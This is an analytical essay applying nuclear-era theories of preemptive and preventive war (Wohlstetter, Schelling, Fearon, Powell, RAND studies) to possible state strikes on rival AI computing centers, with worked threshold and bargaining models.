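# Strikes on AI Computing Centers: Disarming a Rival or Delaying It

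## Two reasons to strike a rival first

A state that attacks a rival first will usually call the attack self-defence, but the threat it fears may be immediate or years away. A government might bomb its rival's missile silos, the hardened shafts that hold nuclear missiles, because it believes the missiles will launch tonight. If the bombers miss half the silos, the attacker may face nuclear retaliation within the hour. A government might also bomb a half-built nuclear reactor because it believes the rival will use the reactor to make a bomb in about five years. The reactor poses no immediate danger, so if the bombers destroy only half of it, the attacker delays the rival's bomb by less than it hoped.

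*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) brought this distinction into writing on artificial intelligence by likening threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects to nuclear deterrence. It named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The abstract compares MAIM to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. The same sentence of the abstract describes the response to a bid for AI dominance as "preventive sabotage", a term that fits a strike on a reactor rather than one on missile silos.

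### Preemptive and preventive attack

A state makes a *preemptive attack* because it believes its rival is about to attack. It makes a *preventive attack* because it expects the rival to be stronger later, whether or not the rival plans to attack now. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force, explains that a preempting state wants to strike first rather than second, while a preventing state wants to fight sooner rather than later. RAND's standard example of preemption is Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, which opened the Six-Day War and devastated the Arab air forces. Its example of prevention is Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility.

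Preemptive and preventive attacks require intelligence services to judge different things. Before a preemptive attack, the weapons that matter already exist, and analysts can at least try to count them. They struggle more to judge the rival's intentions, since it can make visible preparations without having decided to strike. Before a preventive attack, the rival doesn't yet have the weapons, so analysts have to forecast its progress, and that forecast is the weakest part of their assessment. The attacker need only believe that the rival might attack once it has the new weapon.

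International law also distinguishes between the two. According to RAND, it accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually not a preventive one, so a government considering a preventive attack has a motive to call it preemptive. The 2002 US National Security Strategy stretched the meaning of preemption to cover threats that were not yet imminent. The US and British governments then described the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemptive, though RAND classes it as preventive.

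The US Defense Department's definition of preemption, as RAND quotes it, requires "incontrovertible evidence" that an enemy attack is imminent. RAND finds this too narrow for analysis and holds that a state is still preempting if it strikes because an attack looks likely but not certain. That seems right, at least for studying how wars start, because leaders in a crisis act on what they believe and seldom have incontrovertible evidence. Preemptive wars are rare even under this broader definition. RAND calls the 1967 war arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war of the past century, and finds preventive wars far more common, though still infrequent.

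Some first strikes are made for neither reason. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to cripple American naval power before the United States could interfere with its planned conquest of Southeast Asia. RAND leaves such cases out of its study because the motive was conquest. A state that wrecked a competitor's data centers to clear the way for its own dominance would belong in the same category, whatever justification it gave.

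### What the attacker hits

"Preemptive" and "preventive" describe why an attacker moves when it does. They leave open what it aims at.

A *disarming first strike* is an attack meant to destroy enough of a rival's retaliatory forces that the rival cannot hit back effectively. The obstacle is *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack. Wohlstetter (1958) pointed out in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that a large arsenal does not guarantee this ability, because one obsolete bomber with one old bomb might destroy a great many modern aircraft and missiles on the ground.

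A *preventive denial strike* is an attack on a program or facility, meant to delay or stop a capability the rival does not yet have. The strike on Osirak is one example. The strike that American officials considered and rejected against China's nuclear program, before China's first test in 1964, would have been another. Such an attack leaves the rival's existing forces largely intact, so the attacker still has to worry about them afterward.

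Preemption usually targets weapons and prevention usually targets programs, but not always. Long (2008), in *Deterrence*, a history of RAND's work on the subject, recounts that a few Americans advocated war on the Soviet Union before it could build a significant nuclear capability. Their motive was preventive, but once the Soviets had their first few bombs, any such war would have had to begin with a disarming strike to destroy them. So an attack can be preventive and still target the rival's deterrent.

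*Crisis instability* is a condition in which each side gains by striking before the other, so fear of an attack can itself cause one. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could end up in this condition because each feared that the other would attack out of fear. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, defines a crisis as stable when fear of an imminent nuclear attack gives neither side a reason, real or perceived, to launch first. So a government that wrongly thinks its missiles are vulnerable has the same reason to strike early as one that is right.

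Acton also distinguishes crisis stability from the narrower idea of first-strike stability, which concerns only the technical properties of the forces, such as the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles. First-strike stability is necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability, because panic, bad advice or a garbled message can lead a government to strike first even when those properties give it little reason to.

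A secure second-strike capability reduces the danger of a first strike but does not remove it. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, notes that if war already seems likely enough and striking first still offers some advantage, a preemptive strike may look like the least of evils even to a government that knows terribly destructive retaliation will follow. A rivalry can therefore be unstable in a crisis even when neither side can disarm the other. But the advantage of striking first does not by itself make war inevitable, and Powell goes on to study games that remain completely stable despite it.

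Writers in this field use "stability" inconsistently. By Acton's account, the broader phrase "strategic stability" can mean anything from the absence of incentives to use or build nuclear weapons to harmonious relations among states. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, concludes that no clear definition ever emerged. Calling an AI rivalry "stable" is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies what it is stable against.

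### Two senses of "denial"

Long defines deterrence as manipulating an adversary's estimate of the costs and benefits of an action, or, more bluntly, as "the generation of fear". *Deterrence by punishment* discourages an act by threatening costs in return, such as the destruction of an invader's cities. *Deterrence by denial* discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, for example with an army that can stop an invasion at the border. For most of the Cold War, denial was unpromising because nobody could reliably stop long-range nuclear missiles, so punishment came to dominate the theory.

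A denial *strike*, unlike deterrence by denial, is an attack that denies the rival a capability by wrecking whatever would have produced it. A developer practises deterrence by denial against saboteurs when it buries its data center under rock and keeps spare copies of its files elsewhere, while a state that bombs the data center is carrying out a denial strike.

Threatening a denial strike can also work as deterrence by denial. If the rival concludes that its project would never survive to completion, it may decide not to start, and no strike takes place. If it starts anyway, the threat has failed, and the state that made it must either attack or back down.

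### Three questions for any strike

Governments label attacks in whatever way suits them, so it is safer to classify an attack by its circumstances, mainly by asking three questions.

1. What does the target do for the rival today?
2. What can the rival still do after the attack?
3. Does waiting raise the danger of being attacked, or the danger of being outgrown?

A successful attack on the silos leaves the rival with fewer missiles to fire, perhaps none, and the result depends on how many are left. If the attacker waits even until morning, it risks the blow it fears. The half-built reactor adds nothing to the rival's current military strength, so destroying it leaves the rival with all the forces it had before, and a grievance. The risk of waiting in this case is that the rival comes closer to a bomb.

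The question about waiting is the easiest to get wrong, because a preventive strike can be urgent too. In 1981, Israel feared a stronger Iraq in the future. RAND points out that Israel believed it could stop this long-term threat only by striking at once, because its opportunity was closing.

In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in the opposite position, fearing an American attack but having months to act. Acton writes that Khrushchev learned early that year that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer, and that the news partly prompted his decision to send missiles to Cuba. The Americans then considered bombing those missiles because they feared the balance would shift against them. RAND cites the American position as another long-term threat with a short time to act.

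A single target may also have two functions. An airfield can house both bombers that are ready to fly and a workshop that is designing their successors. An attack on it is then partly a disarming strike and partly a denial strike, and it makes sense to ask the questions separately about each function.

### What AI compute is

*AI compute* means the chips, data centers and power supply that developers use to train and run AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues compare its strategic importance to that of uranium in the nuclear era. The comparison captures the scarcity of the best chips but little about how developers use them from day to day, and the three questions depend on that use.

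Developers make a model by training it. A model consists largely of its *weights*, an enormous list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out close to random. In training, the chips run the model on a batch of text or other data, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this a very large number of times over weeks or months. During inference, or running the model, the chips apply the weights, without changing them, to answer a question, write a program or operate software to complete a task.

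Training the most capable models concentrates chips in large data centers. Many thousands of chips work on one job and must repeatedly combine their updates to the model's weights before continuing, so one slow connection can delay them all. Developers therefore put the chips in one site, or a few sites with very fast links between them, and bring in as much electricity as a town uses, or more. However, engineers have found ways to spread a training run over several sites, and the later stages, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, tolerate distance better than the early ones.

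Running a model takes much less coordination than training one. Each copy of a large model typically fits on a single server or a small group of them and runs independently of the others, so an operator can spread copies across many buildings and several countries. Running millions of copies still takes a vast number of chips, but they don't have to be in the same place.

A finished model's weights are a file that fits on a few ordinary storage drives. If the developer keeps a copy in another city, the model survives an attack that destroys the data center's chips, cooling equipment and power lines. Developers also save unfinished weights at intervals during training, so they can resume an interrupted run from the last save if they have enough chips elsewhere. Similarly, destroying a reactor does not destroy a nuclear bomb already built with its plutonium. But the bomb works without the reactor,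 while weights are useless without chips to run on. Losing a large site therefore hurts the rival's next model most directly, and it hurts the use of existing models to the extent that the rival was running them there and has no spare chips.

Strategists worry about the next model. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned above all with *superintelligence*, AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", and with the possibility that one state might have it alone. That state might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, could not effectively resist. In most rivalries, a state that falls behind can still hurt an attacker, but a state this far behind could not, so by waiting it would risk being disarmed as well as outgrown.

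## Disarming strikes and the fear of being struck first

Much of the reasoning about disarming strikes still comes from two 1958 papers on nuclear bombers and missiles. Wohlstetter worked out what a state needs to hit back after an attack, and Schelling examined whether mutual fear alone could start a war.

### What survives the attack

Wohlstetter finished the first version of his paper in November 1958, about a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States had responded by speeding up its bomber and missile programs. He thought much of this response was misguided because Americans saw the contest as a matter of matching Soviet weapons. A weapon deters a surprise attack only if it can survive the attack and then reach its own target, so a government learns very little about deterrence by counting weapons in peacetime.

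Wohlstetter took two journalists as his examples. Richard Rovere had written that even if the Soviets had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be folly. Rovere was assuming that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter supposed that the Americans had spread the bombers over ten sites, in shelters that could survive anything except being inside the bomb crater, and still put the chance of one of them surviving at about one in a million. Joseph Alsop, unlike Rovere, thought that numbers mattered, but believed they favored the United States, because the Soviets would have to hit some 400 American bomber bases in the NATO countries at nearly the same moment. Wohlstetter replied that Alsop had overstated the number of bases by more than a factor of ten.

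In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) made the same point with simpler numbers. Two hundred bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as two thousand that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving, since about two hundred are left either way. He added that if both sides' forces are that exposed, whichever side strikes first will usually be the one that is "ahead."

Surviving is only part of the job. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

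1. It must operate steadily in peacetime, at a cost the country can bear and without intolerable false alarms or accidents.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its leaders must be able to decide to retaliate and to get the order through.
4. It must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission.
5. It must get past active defenses such as fighters and surface-to-air missiles.
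6. It must destroy the target in spite of shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

A force must clear every one of these hurdles to retaliate, and an intelligent attacker will look for the one where it is weakest. Measures that help at one hurdle often hurt at another. The Polaris submarine, then under development, would be hard to find and therefore likely to survive an attack. But an enemy might jam its long-range communications or destroy the stations that sent its orders, and its small missiles could carry fewer decoys to confuse the defenses. Dispersing bombers to more bases helped for a while, but the defender had to spend far more than the attacker. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and a single missile costing about $16 million might destroy it. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the cost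 ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favor.

Wohlstetter was most critical of Thor and Jupiter, medium-range missiles that the United States was about to station in Europe. They would be close to the Soviet Union, where an attack would come with little warning. They used liquid oxygen, so their crews could not keep them fueled for long, and according to press reports there were no plans to shelter them from bombs. They would therefore add little to American retaliation. But because they were so close, they could do great damage in a surprise attack, and Soviet planners might reasonably conclude that this was their purpose. Wohlstetter thought that a force able to strike first but unable to strike back "would tend to provoke rather than to deter general war."

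If both sides have forces like that, the situation resembles a gunfight in a Western. Wohlstetter described a case in which each superpower could destroy the other's society and its retaliatory forces by striking first. Waiting would then be extraordinarily risky, because a first strike would be a side's only reasonable hope of surviving.

*Stability* (1958), a paper on inspection as a safeguard against surprise attack, modeled a similar idea mathematically, with one missile force attacking another. In the model, the balance becomes less stable as missiles improve, unless both sides protect their bases better. A state can therefore lose its second-strike capability because its rival's missiles become more accurate, even if it still has all its weapons.

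Nobody attempted a disarming strike in the 1960s, the decade Wohlstetter was worried about. This is consistent with his claim that deterrence would be "neither inevitable nor impossible" and would take continuing effort, since the superpowers went on to put missiles in silos and submarines. So his bleakest picture, the gunfight, describes what happens when governments neglect the problem.

### The burglar downstairs

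Schelling first published his paper on surprise attack at RAND, and it became the ninth chapter of his 1960 book. It opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may think that the burglar is about to shoot, the burglar may think that the householder thinks so, and either may fire and call it self-defense. A temptation to shoot that is too small to move either man by itself seems able to grow through mutual suspicion until one of them fires. Schelling called this suspected growth a "multiplier" effect and asked whether it could happen to people who were reasoning correctly.

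He first tried writing down a series of probabilities: the chance that the other man wants to shoot, the chance that he thinks I want to, the chance that he thinks I think he wants to, and so on. He gave it up because every term is a separate guess. The later terms can't be derived from the earlier ones, so the series doesn't explain how fear might grow.

He then built a game in which each side scores 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it attacks alone, −0.5 if the other attacks alone, and 0 if both attack. Both sides do best if neither attacks, so two sensible players who trust each other to be sensible will choose peace. Schelling also gave each side a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking even when it shouldn't, whether through irrationality, an accident or a secret preference for war.

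Suppose that chance is 20 percent for each side. If both choose to hold back, there is a 64 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8) that both actually do. The gains and losses from one-sided attacks cancel out, so each side's expected score is 0.64. A side that deliberately attacks has an expected score of only 0.4, so neither chooses to attack. The chance that at least one side attacks anyway is 36 percent, which is alarming, but it would be the same if neither had thought about the other's fears.

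If the chance of an irrational attack rises to 80 percent for each side, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. With these scores, attacking becomes the better choice above 50 percent. A high chance on one side is enough to make both attack. If the first side has an 80 percent chance of irrational attack and the second only 20 percent, the second strikes in self-defense, and the first, knowing this, strikes deliberately as well.

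So among calculating players the fear does not multiply. If the underlying danger is large enough to make somebody attack, war is certain. Otherwise, the risk stays where it started. Schelling got the same answer when he let the players move in turn. This is more reassuring than the burglar story suggests, and writers who cite the story sometimes leave it out. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that each side knows how dangerous the other is. Schelling made that assumption on purpose, because without it he would have been back to guesses about guesses. A government in a real crisis doesn't know how dangerous its rival is, and if it guesses too high, it may attack when the true danger is well below the limit.

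A side can also sometimes benefit from giving up part of its ability to surprise the other. Schelling compares the two sides to business partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since otherwise they can't do business.

The multiplier does appear when fear changes the probability of an attack rather than the decision to attack. Suppose two armed men face each other, and one tightens his finger on the trigger out of fear. The other sees this and grows more frightened too, and the chance that one of them fires rises as each reacts to the other. A committee can behave in much the same way if more of its members vote for war as the danger rises and the outcome depends partly on who attends.

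Schelling's most important version concerns a warning system that can mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft, or an attacking aircraft for a seagull. On a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of surprise will order its forces to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its rival sees the greater danger and may do the same. Neither side has to panic for this to happen, because each adjustment is rational. Depending on the numbers, the adjustments either level off or keep growing.

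Even if it settles, both sides would be better off with less sensitive systems. Neither wants to relax alone, though, and an agreement to relax together would be hard to enforce. Sensitivity depends largely on how long commanders will wait to be sure, which an inspector can't see, and no one could collect damages after a violation that ended in all-out war. Schelling suggested that the richer side might do better to pay for improvements in the other's warning system.

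*Keynes Goes Nuclear*, an essay by Benjamin Wilson, traces this way of thinking to Schelling's training as a Keynesian modeler of national economies in the 1940s. Wilson argues that Schelling took his notion of stability from there, borrowing the idea of a system that adjusts to disturbances and returns to balance, rather than from the logic of rational deterrence, as strategists and historians have long supposed. The warning-system model fits that account well, because in it "stable" means that a scare dies out, even though the risk of war never falls to zero.

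### How likely must an attack look?

A simplified model shows how much fear it takes to make striking first worthwhile. It is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real forces. Suppose that a government thinks its rival may be about to attack. Let C1 be the cost of striking first, mainly the damage from whatever retaliation the rival can still manage. Let C2 be the cost of being struck first, and let p be the chance that the rival is about to strike. Striking costs C1 for certain. Waiting costs C2 if the attack comes and nothing if it doesn't, so on average it costs p × C2. Striking therefore pays when

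p > C1/C2.

Schelling gives a more general rule in a note to his chapter. He compares the odds of being attacked, p/(1 − p), with the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from mistakenly failing to attack. In the simplified model, attacking brings a loss of C1 whether or not the rival was going to attack, so the first loss is C1 and the second is C2 − C1. A strike is worthwhile when p/(1 − p) exceeds C1/(C2 − C1), which rearranges to the threshold above.

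Suppose most of the rival's missiles sit in the open, so that C1 is 20 and C2 is 100. The threshold is then 20 percent. If the government puts the chance of attack at 10 percent, waiting has an expected loss of 10 and striking a loss of 20, so it waits. At 30 percent, the expected loss from waiting rises to 30, so it strikes, even though it sees a 70 percent chance that no attack is coming.

If the rival moves its missiles into submarines and hardened silos, a first strike would bring nearly full retaliation. C1 then rises to 90 while C2 stays at 100, so the threshold becomes 90 percent. A radar report with an even chance of being real, which would have justified a strike before, now falls far below the threshold, and the government can wait to find out whether the report is real.

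The government became more patient because its rival protected missiles that the government might otherwise have destroyed, which raised its threshold for striking first. It would still suffer just as much from an attack as before. This is why Schelling regarded a secure retaliatory force as a benefit to both sides, and why he called a weapon that can hurt only people, and can't damage the other side's striking force, "profoundly defensive". Such a weapon can't reduce the other side's retaliation, so it gives its owner no reason to rush to attack. That is a reason to prefer weapons aimed at cities to weapons aimed at missiles, even though the preference sounds perverse.

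The numbers also show the all-or-nothing pattern of Schelling's game. If both sides have a 20 percent threshold and one believes there is a 25 percent chance that the other will attack irrationally, it strikes. If the other side can follow this reasoning, it sees that an attack is almost certain and strikes too, even if it had always thought its opponent rational. With thresholds of 90 percent, the same 25 percent chance would be a serious worry, but neither side would act on it.

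Real governments also lose things by waiting that have nothing to do with a surprise attack. Wohlstetter mentioned a disastrous defeat in a smaller war, or a revolt among Soviet satellite states that might spread to Russia itself. Suppose that a government which waits and is not attacked still loses 10 in some such way. With vulnerable forces the threshold drops from 20 percent to about 11. With survivable forces it barely moves, from 90 percent to 89. The survivable force makes the decision less sensitive to everything else that may be going wrong. (A loss that consists in the rival's growing stronger over the years belongs to preventive war and works differently.)

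Governments can also raise p on purpose. In the chapter before the one on surprise attack, Schelling describes brinkmanship as the "deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", which a state uses to make its opponent back down. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes this as a tension in his thought and in American policy, both of which sought stability and coercion together. If both sides have survivable forces, a state that raises the apparent chance of war from 5 to 25 percent frightens its opponent, but if the opponent's threshold is 20 percent, the increase gives it a reason to attack.

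### Measuring both sides at once

RAND analysts later used this comparison to judge whole nuclear arsenals. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compares how badly a superpower would fare if it struck first with how badly it could fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. It defines first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower believes the other is motivated to strike first in a crisis. This definition includes Schelling's reciprocal fear because it depends on what each side believes about the other's motives.

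Kent and Thaler developed the method a year later in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*. Their index combines each superpower's ratio of the two costs into a single score. The simplest way to combine the ratios is to multiply them. With the illustrative numbers, the score is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, if both sides have vulnerable forces, and 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, if both have survivable forces. A score near 1 means that neither government would gain much by going first.

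A score in the middle is harder to interpret. If only one side has protected its missiles, the product is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. Two sides with ratios of about 0.42 each would get the same score. But in the first case one government has reason to strike at a 20 percent chance of attack, while in the second neither does until the chance reaches about 42 percent. One government can start a war alone, so anyone using such a product should check the lower ratio before treating the score as reassuring.

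Kent and colleagues at RAND were less alarmed than Wohlstetter. They concluded in 1988 that the American and Soviet forces of the day were not unduly unstable. They also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little by itself and might make matters worse, because stability depended more on the types of weapon and how each side based them than on the totals. For example, a treaty that removed submarines and left exposed missiles in place would reduce both sides' arsenals but also lower their thresholds for striking first.

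Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, applied the method to nationwide missile defenses. They judged first-strike stability to be robust at the time and found that such defenses would generally weaken it if either superpower deployed them in competition with the other's missiles. Under the threshold model, this is probably because a defense that would fail against a full-scale attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, so the attacker would suffer less retaliation. Kent and Thaler allowed that a modest defense against accidental launches or smaller nuclear powers might not weaken stability, but they thought the first phase of the planned American system went beyond that level.

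These studies covered two superpowers whose arsenals analysts could describe in some detail. The index measures the incentives the forces create, but it doesn't estimate p, which depends on the crisis, the leaders and each side's latest intelligence reports.

### Why an advantage is not enough

Powell's 1989 objection concerns that missing quantity, the level of fear of being struck first. If the threshold is low, a little fear would be enough to start a war, but something still has to cause that fear. Powell therefore paired the advantage of going first with a belief that war is already likely.

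The threshold model left out a government's option to back down in a crisis. Suppose a government loses 20 if it strikes first, 100 if it is struck first, and 10 if it concedes the dispute, and that conceding ends the danger. It waits while the chance of attack is below 10 percent and concedes above that. It never strikes, because it would lose twice as much as by conceding. Its rival can work this out and so has less to fear, which makes the rival less likely to attack too.

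Conceding gains a government nothing if it expects its rival to attack anyway. If the dispute is over something worth more than 20, such as the government's own survival, striking becomes the smaller loss once fear passes the threshold. So the advantage of going first leads to war when a government already has some reason to expect an attack and has no tolerable way out. Preemptive wars are rare, which seems to favor this view over the simpler one, though they may be rare partly because governments worked hard to protect their forces.

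The fear of being struck first can therefore drive a rivalry toward war only if two conditions are met. First, the target must be a force that would otherwise retaliate. A half-built reactor doesn't meet this condition, and strategists disagree about whether AI compute does. Second, the strike must sharply reduce the retaliation, which destroying many weapons may not achieve. If an attacker destroys nine-tenths of an arsenal and the remaining tenth can still ruin the attacker's cities, striking first has done little to reduce the damage it could suffer.

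Finally, the spiral starts only if both sides believe a first strike would work. If only the attacker believes this, it may be tempted to strike, but the other side has no reason to panic and fire early. Such a secret is hard to keep in a long rivalry. Khrushchev, for example, learned within a year that the Americans had examined a first strike.

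## Preventive strikes and the fear of a stronger rival

A state may also attack a rival it expects to stay peaceful for years. Levy, in *Preventive War*, defines preventive war as a strategy of using military force "to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states". The declining state expects its bargaining position to weaken and its rival's demands to grow. It also fears that it would have to fight any later war on worse terms.

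According to Levy, German military leaders in 1914 expected to stay strong enough to beat Russia alone for a long time, but they feared that by 1917 Germany might no longer be able to win a war against Russia and France together. Ten years earlier, Japan had gone to war with Russia partly because the trans-Siberian railroad would soon let Russia bring much more force to East Asia. But decline can't be the whole explanation, because Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without going to war. Levy can think of no war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause, which is one reason he prefers to call prevention a strategy rather than a type of war.

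### Why a promise may not be enough

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why a rising state's promise not to exploit its future strength can fail to prevent an attack, even if both states would like to rely on that promise.

He starts by asking why states fight when fighting is costly. Suppose two states dispute $100. Fighting would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each. Both would do better than war with any split that gives each more than $30. Because war is costly, such bargains nearly always exist, so to explain war, one has to show why the two states can't settle on one of them.

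One reason is that each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and each has a motive to bluff. The other is a *commitment problem*. Both states prefer some bargain to war, but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it, and no authority can make it keep its word.

Fearon treats preemptive and preventive war as separate commitment problems. He illustrates preemption with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Schelling's householder, by contrast, would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, and Fearon thinks two states with preferences like those could settle their dispute by talking.

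How bad the gunslingers' problem is depends on how much a state gains by attacking first. Let pf be one state's chance of winning if it attacks first and ps its chance if it is attacked. Let cA and cB be the two sides' costs of war, as shares of what they are fighting over. No peaceful division can last if

pf − ps > cA + cB.

Suppose war would cost each side a tenth of the stake. If the first state wins 55 percent of the time when it attacks first and 45 percent when it is attacked, any division that gives it between 45 and 55 percent leaves neither side better off attacking. If those chances are 70 and 30 percent, each side needs at least 60 percent of the stake to have no reason to attack, and no division can give both sides that much.

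Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. European leaders in July 1914 seem to have held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable bargains and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

Preventive war can occur even when attacking first brings no advantage. A rising state will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and it can't commit today to demanding less. In 1914, Russia could in principle have removed Germany's and Austria's motive for preventive war by promising not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Fearon thinks such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat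 more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been drawn into pursuing one whatever it had intended when it promised.

In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it does not expect an invasion. As Fearon reads it, the danger in 1990 was that Iraq would keep Kuwait, go on to take Saudi Arabia, and control enough oil to have great leverage over the United States, which depended on oil. Nobody in Washington thought that Iraq would then invade the United States. Levy's definition is broader because it also covers the fear of a later war.

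The two states in this model fully understand each other's motives and agree about who is stronger. So the rising state can't solve the problem by proving that it means well, although Fearon accepts that doubts about intentions can make the problem worse. The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could commit itself to fight next year rather than give in to bigger demands, its rival would gain no leverage from growing stronger, and the declining state would have no reason to fight now.

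### The size and speed of the shift

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be before peace breaks down. In his model, two states divide a stream of benefits, period after period. Either can fight to lock in an expected share of everything still to come, but fighting destroys part of it. State 1 is rising and state 2 is declining. They fight if

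δM1(t + 1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)].

- B is the present value of all the benefits, now and in the future.
- M1(t) and M2(t) are what each state can secure for itself by fighting in period t.
- M1(t + 1) is what the rising state can secure by fighting one period later, when it is stronger.
- δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight both states give to a benefit one period away compared with the same benefit now.

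The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the part of the total that neither state can secure by fighting but the two can share if they stay at peace.

Powell derives the condition from what the rising state can credibly offer. It can hand over everything in the current period. In later periods, it will keep at least what it could win by fighting once it is stronger, so it can promise only the rest. If the declining state can get more than the total of these offers by fighting now, it fights.

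For example, suppose the benefits are worth 100 a year and each year counts 0.9 times as much as the year before, so their total value, B, is 1,000. War permanently destroys a fifth of the benefits, leaving 800 for the winner. The rising state has a 30 percent chance of winning this year and a 70 percent chance next year.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 560 (0.7 × 800) and its rival 240, so the surplus is 200. Next year the rival could expect 560 from fighting, which is worth 504 today. The shift is therefore 504 − 240, or 264, which is more than the surplus. The declining state does better by fighting, because taking all 100 this year and accepting what its rival leaves it afterward would be worth only 496, compared with 560 from war.

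War leaves both sides worse off than a lasting agreement would. If they split the benefits 60 to 40 every year, the declining state would get 600 and the rising state 400, far more than the 240 the rising state can expect from a war. The rising state would sign such an agreement today. Next year, though, it could get 560 by fighting, so a deal worth 400 would no longer satisfy it. The declining state knows this, so the agreement is worthless to it.

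The result is different if the same forty-point rise takes ten years, at four points a year. After the first year the rival could expect 272 from fighting, which is worth about 245 today. The shift is then about 5, far below the surplus of 200. The declining state still weakens relative to its rival every year, but it keeps so much in the meantime that a war isn't worth what it would destroy.

Fearon's condition is easier to meet. In his model, war is rational for the declining state if

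δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²,

where p1 and p2 are the rising state's chances of winning now and in the next period, and cB is the declining state's cost of war, counted in periods of benefits. Suppose δ is again 0.9 and the cost is two years' worth of everything in dispute. A rise from 30 to 36 percent is then enough. The gap comes largely from who makes the demands. Fearon lets the rising state make them, so it keeps everything that peace saves, and the declining state can expect nothing better later than it would get from a war. Powell's condition tests whether even the most generous promise the rising state could keep would fall short. How the two sides bargain can therefore matter as much as how fast power shifts.

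For very patient states facing a single shift, Powell's condition reduces to

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, the chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, it would have to rise by more than 100 points, which is impossible. So in this model no decline, however steep, justifies a war that would ruin half of what the two sides are fighting over. Nuclear-armed rivals might well face a war like that, so a government that wants to stop one of them has reason to look for something cheaper, such as a limited strike.

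A rising state may also reduce the danger by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its neighbors make matching gains, and sometimes did. But a concession can itself shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. Powell's analysis suggests that such a concession makes war certain only if it changes the odds of victory by a large jump. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, that jump is again about 25 points.

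Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A state must pay for deterrence every year, and it may prefer one costly war to paying forever. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying far enough ahead of the Soviet Union would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether they had a duty to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". He apparently believed that deterrence would work but doubted that the country could afford it indefinitely.

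### When the rival hides what it is building

In Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war, power shifts without either side choosing it, as it might through economic growth, and both sides can see the shift coming. Debs and Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government chooses to make. A rival can therefore try to deter the government from making them.

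Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails if the investment is perfectly visible, because the other state's threat of preventive war deters the would-be investor. If the investment can stay hidden, a government may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the new capability only when it is too late to stop. Its adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that any program exists.

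A government can have reason to attack on weak evidence. Suppose it suspects that a sealed building holds a weapons program. Destroying the program would bring the government a benefit of 30, and attacking would do it a harm of 10 whether or not the program was there. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance that the program exists is above one in three. At 40 percent the government attacks, even though it will more likely than not destroy a building with no weapons program in it. The owner can't prevent this by announcing that there is no program, because an owner with something to hide would say the same, but letting inspectors in might help.

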